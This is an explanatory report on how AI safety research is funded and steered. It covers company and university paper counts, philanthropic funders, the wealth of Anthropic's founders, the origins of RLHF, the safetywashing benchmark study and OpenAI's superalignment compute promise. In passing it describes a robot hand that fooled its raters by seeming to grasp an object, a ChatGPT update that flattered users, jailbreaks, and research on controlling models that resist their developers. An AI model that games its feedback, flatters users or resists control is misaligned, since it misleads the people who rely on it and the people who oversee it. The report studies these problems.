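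Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on both commercial incentives and a belief among researchers that future AI could cause a catastrophe. The journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), also cites "commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns". The paper counts can't be used to separate these motives, because someone who sincerely fears a catastrophe and someone who wants to avoid bad publicity about a current product might both choose to study future models.

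### Who writes and pays for the papers

The conference classification study also included a full-text search of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the frontier developers' own research groups. About 600 papers had a link that a language model could verify. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was credited in 120 papers, followed among philanthropic funders by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with 8.

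Safety papers with no link to an organisation on the list rose from 4 in 2019 to 804 in 2026, which was about 85% of the total increase. The share with a link fell from 5 of 9 papers to 150 of the 954 whose text the team could retrieve, or 16%. The team estimated that its search missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

A paper may depend on a company even if the search found no link to one on the list. Its authors may have money from a company that was not on the list, or they may depend on a developer's model without a formal tie to the developer. The search covered only the affiliations on the first page and the opening part of the acknowledgements, so it could also miss a credit in an appendix.

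*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers AI research as a whole, using acknowledgements to trace the funding of about 49,800 papers at ten conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public and nonprofit bodies funded 51% of papers and industry funded 10%, while 39% named no funder. "Industry" here means any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit, so it includes more than the Big Tech companies in the title.

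These shares are minimums, since company employees may not acknowledge their salary as funding. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research that looked at financial ties and found a much larger share: 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with ties to large technology companies. The 10% and 59% figures come from different sets of papers, so part of the gap may reflect the subject. They also measure different things, a grant for a particular paper and an author's past or present ties, and either could influence what someone studies.

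Companies' papers also attract more attention than their number suggests. Among the papers from 2018 to 2022 that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, 12% of those with industry funding reached a high citation rate, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another. In the data that Strauss and colleagues collected, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. The quality of the work or the fame of the employer may explain these differences as much as money does. Citations still matter to the research agenda, because researchers often choose a topic after reading others' work. A widely read company paper may prompt many university papers that no search for funding would connect to the company.

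Gnewuch and Ruas's study is good evidence that industry became a larger funder of AI research. It is weak evidence about who funds safety research now, because it does not separate safety from the rest of AI and its data end just as ChatGPT was starting to attract public attention.

### How the method changes the answer

The choice of categories may affect the results more than any counting error. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) started with 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. A topic with 300 papers would make up about 10% of the field if only the first group counted as safety research, but less than 5% if all three did.

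The counts of company research differ in the same way. The Future of Life Institute leaves out papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) because it wants to track work on extreme risks. Strauss and colleagues treat hallucinations as one of the high-risk subjects that companies neglect. The conference classification puts safety, truthfulness and fairness in separate classes, so its 4.2% excludes most research on bias. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences, measures ethics and race separately from safety. Someone who counts discrimination as a safety problem would find a much larger field than the conference classification shows, with different gaps.

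Language models make it possible to sort tens of thousands of papers, but even a small error rate matters when most papers are irrelevant. The conference classification judged 53,466 papers not to be about safety. Wrongly labelling 1% of that many papers as safety research would add about 535, equal to almost a quarter of the 2,328 safety papers it reported, though the true error rate could be higher or lower. The team published its instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper, so others can check the labels. Errors would be especially damaging in the smallest subfields. A model that reads only an abstract could easily file a paper on a deliberately deceptive model under deception instead of model organisms.

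Company blogs make comparisons between developers unreliable. Anthropic has published the most safety papers by the Index's count, followed by Google DeepMind. But at the three conferences, Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. The two counts cover different periods, and the conference count includes any paper with at least one author from the company. Anthropic also publishes some alignment research only on a separate blog, which a search of conferences or its main research page would miss. Delaney and colleagues counted Anthropic's regular interpretability updates because the company called them papers on its website, but they did not count similar posts from Google DeepMind.

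Other work never becomes public. Delaney and colleagues warn that robustness research may be less neglected than it looks, because companies may withhold a defence if publishing it would help attackers get round it. Companies may also withhold results that would help a competitor. A low count of published papers can therefore mean that a company has done nothing on a subject or that it has done a great deal without publishing it.

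Counting papers also gives minor and major results equal weight. Zach Stein-Perlman, whose *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024* became the basis for the Index's figures, planned to have safety researchers score each paper but gave up, largely because he expected trouble finding scorers. He also mostly ignored papers that companies wrote with outside researchers, a choice he called "pretty bad".

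### What the counts show about influence

The counts show some of the differences one would expect if companies' interests shaped their research. Companies publish less than universities on bias, misinformation and medicine, where findings could embarrass them or invite lawsuits, and more on factual errors, which make their products less useful. But companies and universities also have different skills. A university with a medical school has doctors to work with and patients to study, so it might publish more on medicine even if companies had no reason to avoid the subject.

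Companies' direct interest in their own papers cannot fully explain why some topics are neglected by both companies and universities. Universities published as little as companies on persuasion and addiction, and conference papers on control and multi-agent safety are also rare. Some of these topics may be neglected because they are difficult or new. But universities are an imperfect comparison, because they often need company data and their researchers move into company jobs and back. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers with authors from both sides, but noted that people often moved between them. Professors might therefore avoid a topic that would not help their students get hired.

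The timing of changes in research topics gives some support to the idea that they depend on what researchers are able to study. In the conference papers, robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Papers on dangerous capabilities and deception, which had been almost absent, also began to appear. Such research would have been difficult before models were capable enough to deceive anyone or help with anything dangerous. But the companies also grew much richer and more prominent over the same years, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

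The growth in safety research outside the dedicated organisations is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a few funders and companies set the agenda by paying for it. About 5% of the safety papers whose text the team could retrieve credited Open Philanthropy, and five out of six papers in 2026 had no detected link to any organisation on the list. But the newcomers may have inherited their topics, as new researchers did from their supervisors in the invented field described earlier. For example, they may choose interpretability because earlier funding produced its tools and well-known papers.

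The conference data could help test this. One could compare the topics of the 150 linked papers from 2026 with those of the 804 others, then check whether researchers without links took up each topic before or after the companies and their funders did. If they usually came later, and favoured topics with ready-made tools over equally feasible ones without them, that would suggest earlier funding had influenced their choices. If they came first, the funders might only have followed the field.

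## Philanthropic money and its growing source in AI wealth

A single fortune paid for some of the tools and training available to newcomers to safety research. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, estimated in early 2025 that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He thought many organisations in the field got about 80% of their budgets from the foundation.

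### How one funder came to dominate

Good Ventures has worked without full-time staff and relied on two research organisations to recommend grants. GiveWell looks for cost-effective charities, and Coefficient Giving's staff choose the AI grants.

Coefficient became dominant partly by starting early. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that worrying about AI "seemed a lot weirder" ten years ago. Coefficient reasoned that even a low probability of an enormous outcome justified attention, but few large donors agreed. One that did, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed in 2022 along with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, and charities that had counted on its grants lost that funding.

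Coefficient also paid to train future safety researchers. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists scholarships for PhD students, online courses that trained more than 4,500 people, and MATS, the mentoring programme in which staff of the big developers take part. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. If new researchers tend to keep their mentors' topics, grants like these could shape the research agenda long after the money is spent.

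Coefficient's technical safety grants rose from about $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025. It expects to give about $1 billion for AI safety in 2026, but that total also covers policy, training and security, so technical grants won't necessarily grow sevenfold. In November 2025 the technical team had three grant investigators, or about $47 million of that year's grants for each. Julian Hazell, a Coefficient grantmaker, estimated that between 30 and 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

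The shortage of staff has itself affected the agenda. Hazell reported that the technical team tripled as its grants grew, and that the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. If he is right, there was good work in 2024 that nobody had time to assess. Coefficient has admitted that it was slow to act on its own view that better AI models made technical safety research more worthwhile. Nobody at Coefficient seems to have stood to gain from this delay, but it affected the whole field because Coefficient is such a large funder.

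Coefficient has since moved towards designing projects itself. Its staff identify a gap, outline an organisation to fill it and look for a founder. They closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this work, so researchers with unfashionable ideas have one fewer place to send them. But the projects Coefficient wants include a scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors, which developers might not choose to fund.

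### When Good Ventures withdrew

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes". They made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area, and the foundation said the decision did not reflect the value of the work. Todd's list of what it had stopped funding included many think tanks that leaned Republican and many outside the US. It also included research on digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally) and groups tied to the rationalist community, an online movement in which many early ideas about AI risk circulated. These groups included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the two organisations that made up most of the field in 2014.

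The withdrawal is a rough natural experiment, because the funder's decision changed while the research questions stayed the same. In an online discussion, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a contributor described the effects on the research group Rethink Priorities, which had relied on Good Ventures for much of its recent work on invertebrates. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect research through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The contributor thought the group had also lost significant money for digital sentience and had replaced some of it, but without long-term commitments. Another participant relayed a statement by Oliver Habryka that his organisation Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, had been cut off.

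In October 2025, sixteen months after the announcement, Berger said that Good Ventures would again consider work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. Moskovitz later helped pay for a new grants programme that Habryka set up.

A decision about less than 5% of one foundation's grants left whole lines of research looking for money. The evidence is thin, since it comes mostly from organisations that needed new donors and had reason to stress their losses, and nobody seems to have counted the projects that stopped. Still, it suggests that the funder's preferences shaped the agenda, though not that a financial interest did, because research on shrimp has no bearing on the price of Facebook or Anthropic shares.

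### The size of the new fortunes

The next large source of philanthropic money is the AI industry. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. The value of these pledges depends on how many shares they hold and the share price.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* made an early estimate of the founders' pledges in March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion and Forbes estimated that each founder owned about 1.8% of it. On those figures, each stake was worth $6.84 billion, and the 80% each founder had pledged to give away was worth about $5.5 billion. (Transformer rounded this down to $5.4 billion, or $37.8 billion for all seven.) Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing provided a share count to replace the ownership estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s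 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported about 240 million shares for each founder, and Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported 1.69 billion shares for all seven.

| Date in 2026 | Basis | Founders' combined stake | Pledged 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion valuation, 1.8% each | $48 billion | $38 billion |
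| October filing | 1.69 billion shares at about $59, the last private price | $99 billion | $79 billion |
| 18 November | The same shares at the listing price of $83 | $140 billion | $112 billion |
| 23 November | The same shares at $87.64 | $148 billion | $118 billion |

The last two rows assume that the founders sold no shares in the listing. On these figures, the pledge's value tripled in nine months without any new promises, and it could fall just as easily. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may also have to wait up to a year to sell.

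Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. The Fund, the pledges and the match total $156 billion at $95 a share, or $136 billion at the listing price.

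All of these sums move with Anthropic's share price. On the second day of trading, the price fell from $97.17 to $88.91, which cut the Fund's value by about $7 billion, seven times what Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $221 billion at the $850 billion valuation the company reached earlier in 2026. The foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of the year, less than 0.5% of the stake's value. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models.

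In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe forecast that AI wealth would add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July debate with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, Berger calculated that spending 10% a year of about $400 billion in assets would come to $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The assets now look larger, since the founders' pledges, the other Anthropic shares and the OpenAI Foundation's stake total about $470 billion at Anthropic's listing price.

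The 10% is more doubtful. Reich pointed out that wealthy people have tended to give at a rate of 1% to 1.5% a year, even during earlier campaigns to get them to give more. At 1.5%, $400 billion yields only $6 billion a year. At 5%, the rate American law requires of private foundations, it yields $20 billion. Reich also worries about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors their tax break at once but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted 15% to 20% but said the industry doesn't publish figures for individual funds, so some may sit untouched for decades.

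### Will AI donors favour work that suits them?

Critics inside and outside the effective altruism movement, which urges people to give where the money does the most measurable good, expect this wealth to tilt safety research. Their argument has five premises:

1. Money from AI companies will make up a large part of safety philanthropy.
2. The donors have a stake in those companies and share their view of what safety requires.
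3. They will therefore prefer technical research to advocacy, to campaigns for a pause in AI development and to criticism of their own companies.
4. Other funders will not make up the difference.
5. Researchers and organisations will go where the money is.

If all five hold, the agenda shifts towards what the companies can live with, even if every donor is sincere.

The claim about scale could hold even if much of the money goes to other causes, because safety philanthropy is so small that a small share of the new money could dominate it. Transformer noted that donors who follow GiveWell's advice will be paying for bed nets and malaria medicine. In July Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected considerably more funding for such work, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story.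 But 2.5% of $40 billion would equal everything Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026. If donors give away only $6 billion a year, matching that spending would take a sixth of their giving. The first premise therefore depends more on how fast people give than on how many of them prefer global health.

The founders will certainly keep a stake. The 20% they have not pledged is worth about $28 billion at the listing price. They also keep control. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders gets a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, though a separate trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest, elects most of the board. According to Sataua, a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how that vote is cast. By contrast, an employee who sells all their shares and donates the proceeds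 has only a job and perhaps some friendships left to protect.

Coefficient's own ties to Anthropic are less direct. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Asked about the impression that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger told Smith that it definitely is not.

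Shared belief is at least as plausible an explanation as a shared financial stake, and the belief came first. Many people joined Anthropic because they already thought that learning to make advanced models safe required building them. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one effective altruism conference, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. A donor who thinks a pause is unworkable will turn down a group that campaigns for one, whether or not she owns shares. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing her group money because it serves Anthropic's interests, but the refusal alone doesn't show whether she is right.

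The prediction that donors will neglect advocacy is too simple as it stands. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and by March its employees had donated about $400,000 to the campaigns of four politicians, including prominent supporters of AI regulation. AI money plainly does pay for politics. What it may not pay for is politics that would stop the donors' companies from building more powerful models, and Transformer thought it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would see little of it. It expected more for alignment research and for evaluations that feed into Anthropic's own safety policy, although METR, for one, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of Coefficient more credible, if anything.)

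The law also pushes large foundations towards research. As a private foundation, Good Ventures cannot pay for election campaigns and can do very little to support lobbying. Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for either. A foundation with no stake in AI would face the same limits as Good Ventures, so a lack of foundation money for lobbying is poor evidence of self-interest. Individual employees and founders face fewer limits, so how they use their own money will be better evidence.

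Other funders' ability to fill the gaps depends partly on their size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, openly favours restrictions such as speed limits and off-switches for AI. It planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, against Coefficient's $1 billion. Coefficient concedes that it and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and it wants other funders to "correct our blind spots". It also says that it can usually offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the next thing Good Ventures would fund. This is Coefficient's own estimate, and it has an interest in attracting donors. But part of the difference comes from good projects that Good Ventures had chosen not to support, so Coefficient is also admitting, in rough terms, how much one donor's preferences can reduce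 what its money achieves.

New donors could correct those blind spots only if they make their own choices, as Transformer observed, and many will be tempted to defer to existing grantmakers instead. Even Reich, a critic of concentrated philanthropy, recommends organisations like Coefficient to them. In his experience, Silicon Valley donors want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, and giving the money to an experienced grantmaker is one of the few ways to do all three. Berger expects the donors of well under half of the new money to defer to existing organisations. But even independent funders may think alike. The OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient already fund some of the same areas, and the foundation hired one of Coefficient's senior staff to lead its work on disease.

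There is better support for the claim that funding shapes what organisations work on. Rethink Priorities could not continue as before when Good Ventures withdrew, and in Holman and Bruner's model, a field can drift when funders only expand the groups they like. An organisation that gets 80% of its budget from one funder also has a strong reason to consider that funder's reaction before choosing a topic.

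The argument is strongest for the narrow set of work that would halt or sharply limit the donors' companies, but it is a weak forecast about advocacy in general. It can be tested once most Anthropic employees can sell their shares, by about May 2027. If donors with Anthropic shares then avoid groups that call for binding limits, while donors with similar beliefs but no shares support them, financial interest would be the more likely explanation. If both kinds of donor avoid these groups, their beliefs would explain it just as well.

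### Reich and Berger on philanthropy and democracy

Reich would object to large foundations even if they made perfect funding choices. He describes big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence", which makes it a form of power that calls for scrutiny in a democracy rather than gratitude. In his view, foundations are justified when they pay for long experiments that governments and markets won't risk. They should then present the results to the public, which decides through its legislatures whether to adopt them.

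Berger sees a billionaire's giving, like anyone else's, as an attempt to act on a personal idea of the good, and he thinks Reich's demand for public justification leaves too little room for freedom. He also doubts that democracies reliably look after everyone. Children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine don't vote in American elections, and their parents have too little money to interest drug companies. He told Smith that philanthropy is the right tool for causes that have a strong ethical case but that neither markets nor a majority of voters will support.

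Reich answered that people may act on their convictions, but that this doesn't entitle them to tax subsidies, permanent institutions and light accountability. Reich and Berger disagree less about the subsidies, because Berger complained that American tax law favours rich donors, above all those who give shares that have risen in value. Most AI wealth is in such shares.

Applied to AI safety, Berger's argument is a good defence of having philanthropic money in the field. He says that Redwood Research would not exist without it and that governments were never going to move as fast. His argument is a weaker defence of letting a few donors set the priorities. People who might catch malaria have no say in the American budget, but many of the people AI affects vote where its developers are based, and they could be asked which risks worry them most. Unlike Moskovitz, who did not make his money from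 malaria, the new donors made theirs from the technology that the research is supposed to keep in check.

Some of Coefficient's grants have followed the path Reich recommends. Coefficient paid for Cybench, a test of whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and for early work at Redwood on controlling models that resist their developers. State institutes now use the test and pursue the research. But officials adopted both without a vote in any legislature, so a private funder's judgement about which dangers to measure became part of how governments measure them.

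## Why companies favour safety work that improves their products

Inside a frontier AI developer, safety research competes with products for money, staff and chips. Some of this research also benefits the business. A company that stops its chatbot from inventing facts has a better product to sell. Stopping the chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon helps the company avoid scandals and lawsuits, and careful testing may satisfy a regulator. The company gains much less from research that could delay a release.

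Delaying a model's release is expensive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise sales by a tenth, holding it back for a month to investigate a worrying test result would cost about $560 million, and more if some customers left for a rival. But a premature release may mostly harm people who never bought anything from the company, so the company would bear only part of the harm.

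When it raised money in September 2025, Anthropic told investors that its safety research on alignment and interpretability was among the things that "underpin the performance and reliability of our models" (Anthropic, 2025). Companies stress commercial benefits to investors, so this doesn't establish why Anthropic's researchers chose these subjects. But it suggests that executives find such work easy to justify to people who expect a return.

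### How RLHF went from a safety paper to a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as safety research. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Writing the formula for that reward is hard even for a task like cleaning a table, and a program may find a way to score well without doing what people wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, linked this problem to fears about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. The researchers also had a practical motive, because a solution would let developers use reinforcement learning on many more tasks. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was on the team.

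Their method replaced the formula with people's judgements:

1. The program plays a video game or controls a simulated robot.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A reward model, which is a separate neural network, learns to predict these choices. If it gives the clips total scores of R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub>, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability e<sup>R<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>R<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>R<sub>2</sub></sup>).
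4. The program practises to earn a high predicted score, while people go on comparing new clips.

If the reward model gives two clips scores of 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. If people keep choosing the second, training adjusts the scores. People had to judge less than 1% of the program's interactions, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

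OpenAI later applied the method to language models, using written answers instead of clips. In early 2022 it introduced InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained on sample answers and on people's rankings of the model's own answers. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, so human feedback had improved OpenAI's product more than the extra size did. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in a similar way, that November.

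The method also made models somewhat safer. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one test, and produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful. It found no significant improvement in bias. Developers have since used human feedback to train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests.

But the answers that raters approve of may be neither true nor good for them. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. In April 2025 the company withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The problem is also relevant to psychologists who study dependence on chatbots, since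 lonely users might well approve of flattery.

Christiano and colleagues designed training from human feedback for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour even if they can't demonstrate it. The method offers much less protection when people can't recognise good behaviour, for example when a model writes more code than anyone can check. Researchers have tried to extend human feedback to such cases, and this work belongs to the largest category of company safety papers. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve this problem, because customers will pay more for work they can trust without checking it.

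### Safety scores that rise with capability

If safety and usefulness often improve together, a company can present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named their paper, *Safetywashing*, after this practice. They tried to measure how much opportunity there was for it by examining benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models.

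Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They combined the test results using principal component analysis, which gives more weight to the tests that best separate strong models from weak ones. The score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, which measures how similarly the two rank the models. Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E on capability and B, A, C, E, D on safety. Four models' ranks differ by one place, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8, or 80%.

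For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on overseeing stronger models | QuALITY | 88.8% |
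| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating age, gender and racial groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round a model's safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding unethical conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
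| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. The negative correlations suggest that some dangers grow as models improve. The WMDP result is nearly true by definition, because a model loses points for every dangerous question it answers correctly. The sycophancy result is more informative. It was almost the same for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, so RLHF can't be the only cause.

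The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when a model gets more answers right. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with only 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error. A company that reported the Brier score could therefore appear to have taught its model to recognise its own uncertainty when it had only made the model more accurate.

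Ren and colleagues attributed safetywashing to public relations, to grant applicants who describe capability research as safety, and to a habit of treating anything a safety team produces as safety research. They didn't measure how common any of these causes is. They criticised Google DeepMind for using a version of the BBQ bias test as a safety measure even though its correlation with capability was 76.8%. An honest researcher could make the same mistake, because it is hard to tell in advance which benchmarks track capability.

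In an online discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the team's summary of the study, one reader objected that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so the correlations might describe the history of AI rather than the benchmarks. Adamk, one of the team, accepted that the correlations don't show cause and effect and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical way to start asking which safety problems will persist as models grow. Adamk also largely agreed with another reader that a benchmark is of little use for advertising if every model gets about the same score, however high the correlation.

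The team advised safety researchers to leave properties that correlate strongly with capability to the people working on capability, since those properties would probably improve anyway. That is sensible if the benchmark measures the danger itself. But ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, and the more capable models that did better on it behaved worse in MACHIAVELLI's games. A rising ETHICS score might therefore hide a lack of progress in how models behave.

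Correlation with capability also imperfectly predicts what companies will neglect. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability, yet companies publish a good deal on robustness, probably because a successful jailbreak is embarrassing and easy for a journalist to demonstrate.

### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI argued that RLHF would not be enough, because people can't reliably supervise such systems. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had helped invent RLHF, led the team.

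The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the chips OpenAI had already secured when it made the promise. If a company's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the original amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the 20% it had promised. These accounts came mostly from people who had left or were unhappy, but OpenAI had published no figures that outsiders could use to check whether it was keeping its promise.

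Outsiders still can't tell how much computing power goes to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects the available estimates. OpenAI put about three quarters of its 2024 spending on computing power into research and development, and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of this spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. None of these figures separates safety from other uses, but they suggest that safety researchers compete for chips with colleagues building the next model at least as much as with paying customers.

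Gan, an economist, also built a mathematical model of the trade-off. It covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts at everything. Gan assumes that the developer initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. In the model, the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its computing power, so cutting its share by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, slows it by only about 5%.

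In one version of Gan's model, customers can't use the chips that become free when the period ends. The best fixed division then gives safety 14.3% and capability research 40.7%, and leaves customers with the same 45%. No milestone arrives more than 1.2 months late, and the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 55%. The 75% is an assumption too, and much of the benefit depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Someone weighing everyone's interests would probably accept a month's delay for a large reduction in risk, but a company that expects a rival to overtake it in that month might refuse, even if it believed the same figures.

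A legal minimum for safety spending may not solve this, because a company could meet it with projects like RLHF, which are real safety research but also help the company build and sell more powerful models. Gan mentions a 2024 proposal by Bengio and others to reserve at least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed share in advance has little downside as long as safety research doesn't also speed up capability. If it does, the best fixed rule leaves the probability of catastrophe 7 to 11 percentage points higher than a choice made with full knowledge of how the research works.

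### Who sets the budget at Anthropic

In a stock market filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". The company can move chips between research, model development and customers, so safety researchers could lose capacity without anyone announcing a cut. Whether this happens depends on Anthropic's managers and the people who can replace them.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven founders split control of Anthropic. The trust elects most of the board and can remove the directors it elects. The founders jointly hold a single share that decides who fills the remaining seats and outvotes all the public investors on most other matters. If most of the founders can't agree, their share splits its votes in the same proportions as the public vote. The share disappears once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days.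 Amazon and Google hold shares that mostly carry no votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Ordinary investors therefore can't force Anthropic to spend either less or more on safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty allows the board to give up some profit for safety but doesn't specify how much.

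The trust could protect the safety budget only by using its votes to replace directors, a drastic response to a dispute about chips. Of its four current trustees, one runs a global health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one chaired the Federal Reserve, and one studies physics at Harvard. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and thinks the founders and employees together could overrule it.

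The founders' beliefs therefore matter more than an ordinary chief executive's would, but competition limits how far the founders can act on them. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates its own AI research. A founder willing to give up a month's revenue for safety might still refuse to give up the company's lead.

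### Embarrassing findings and staff pressure

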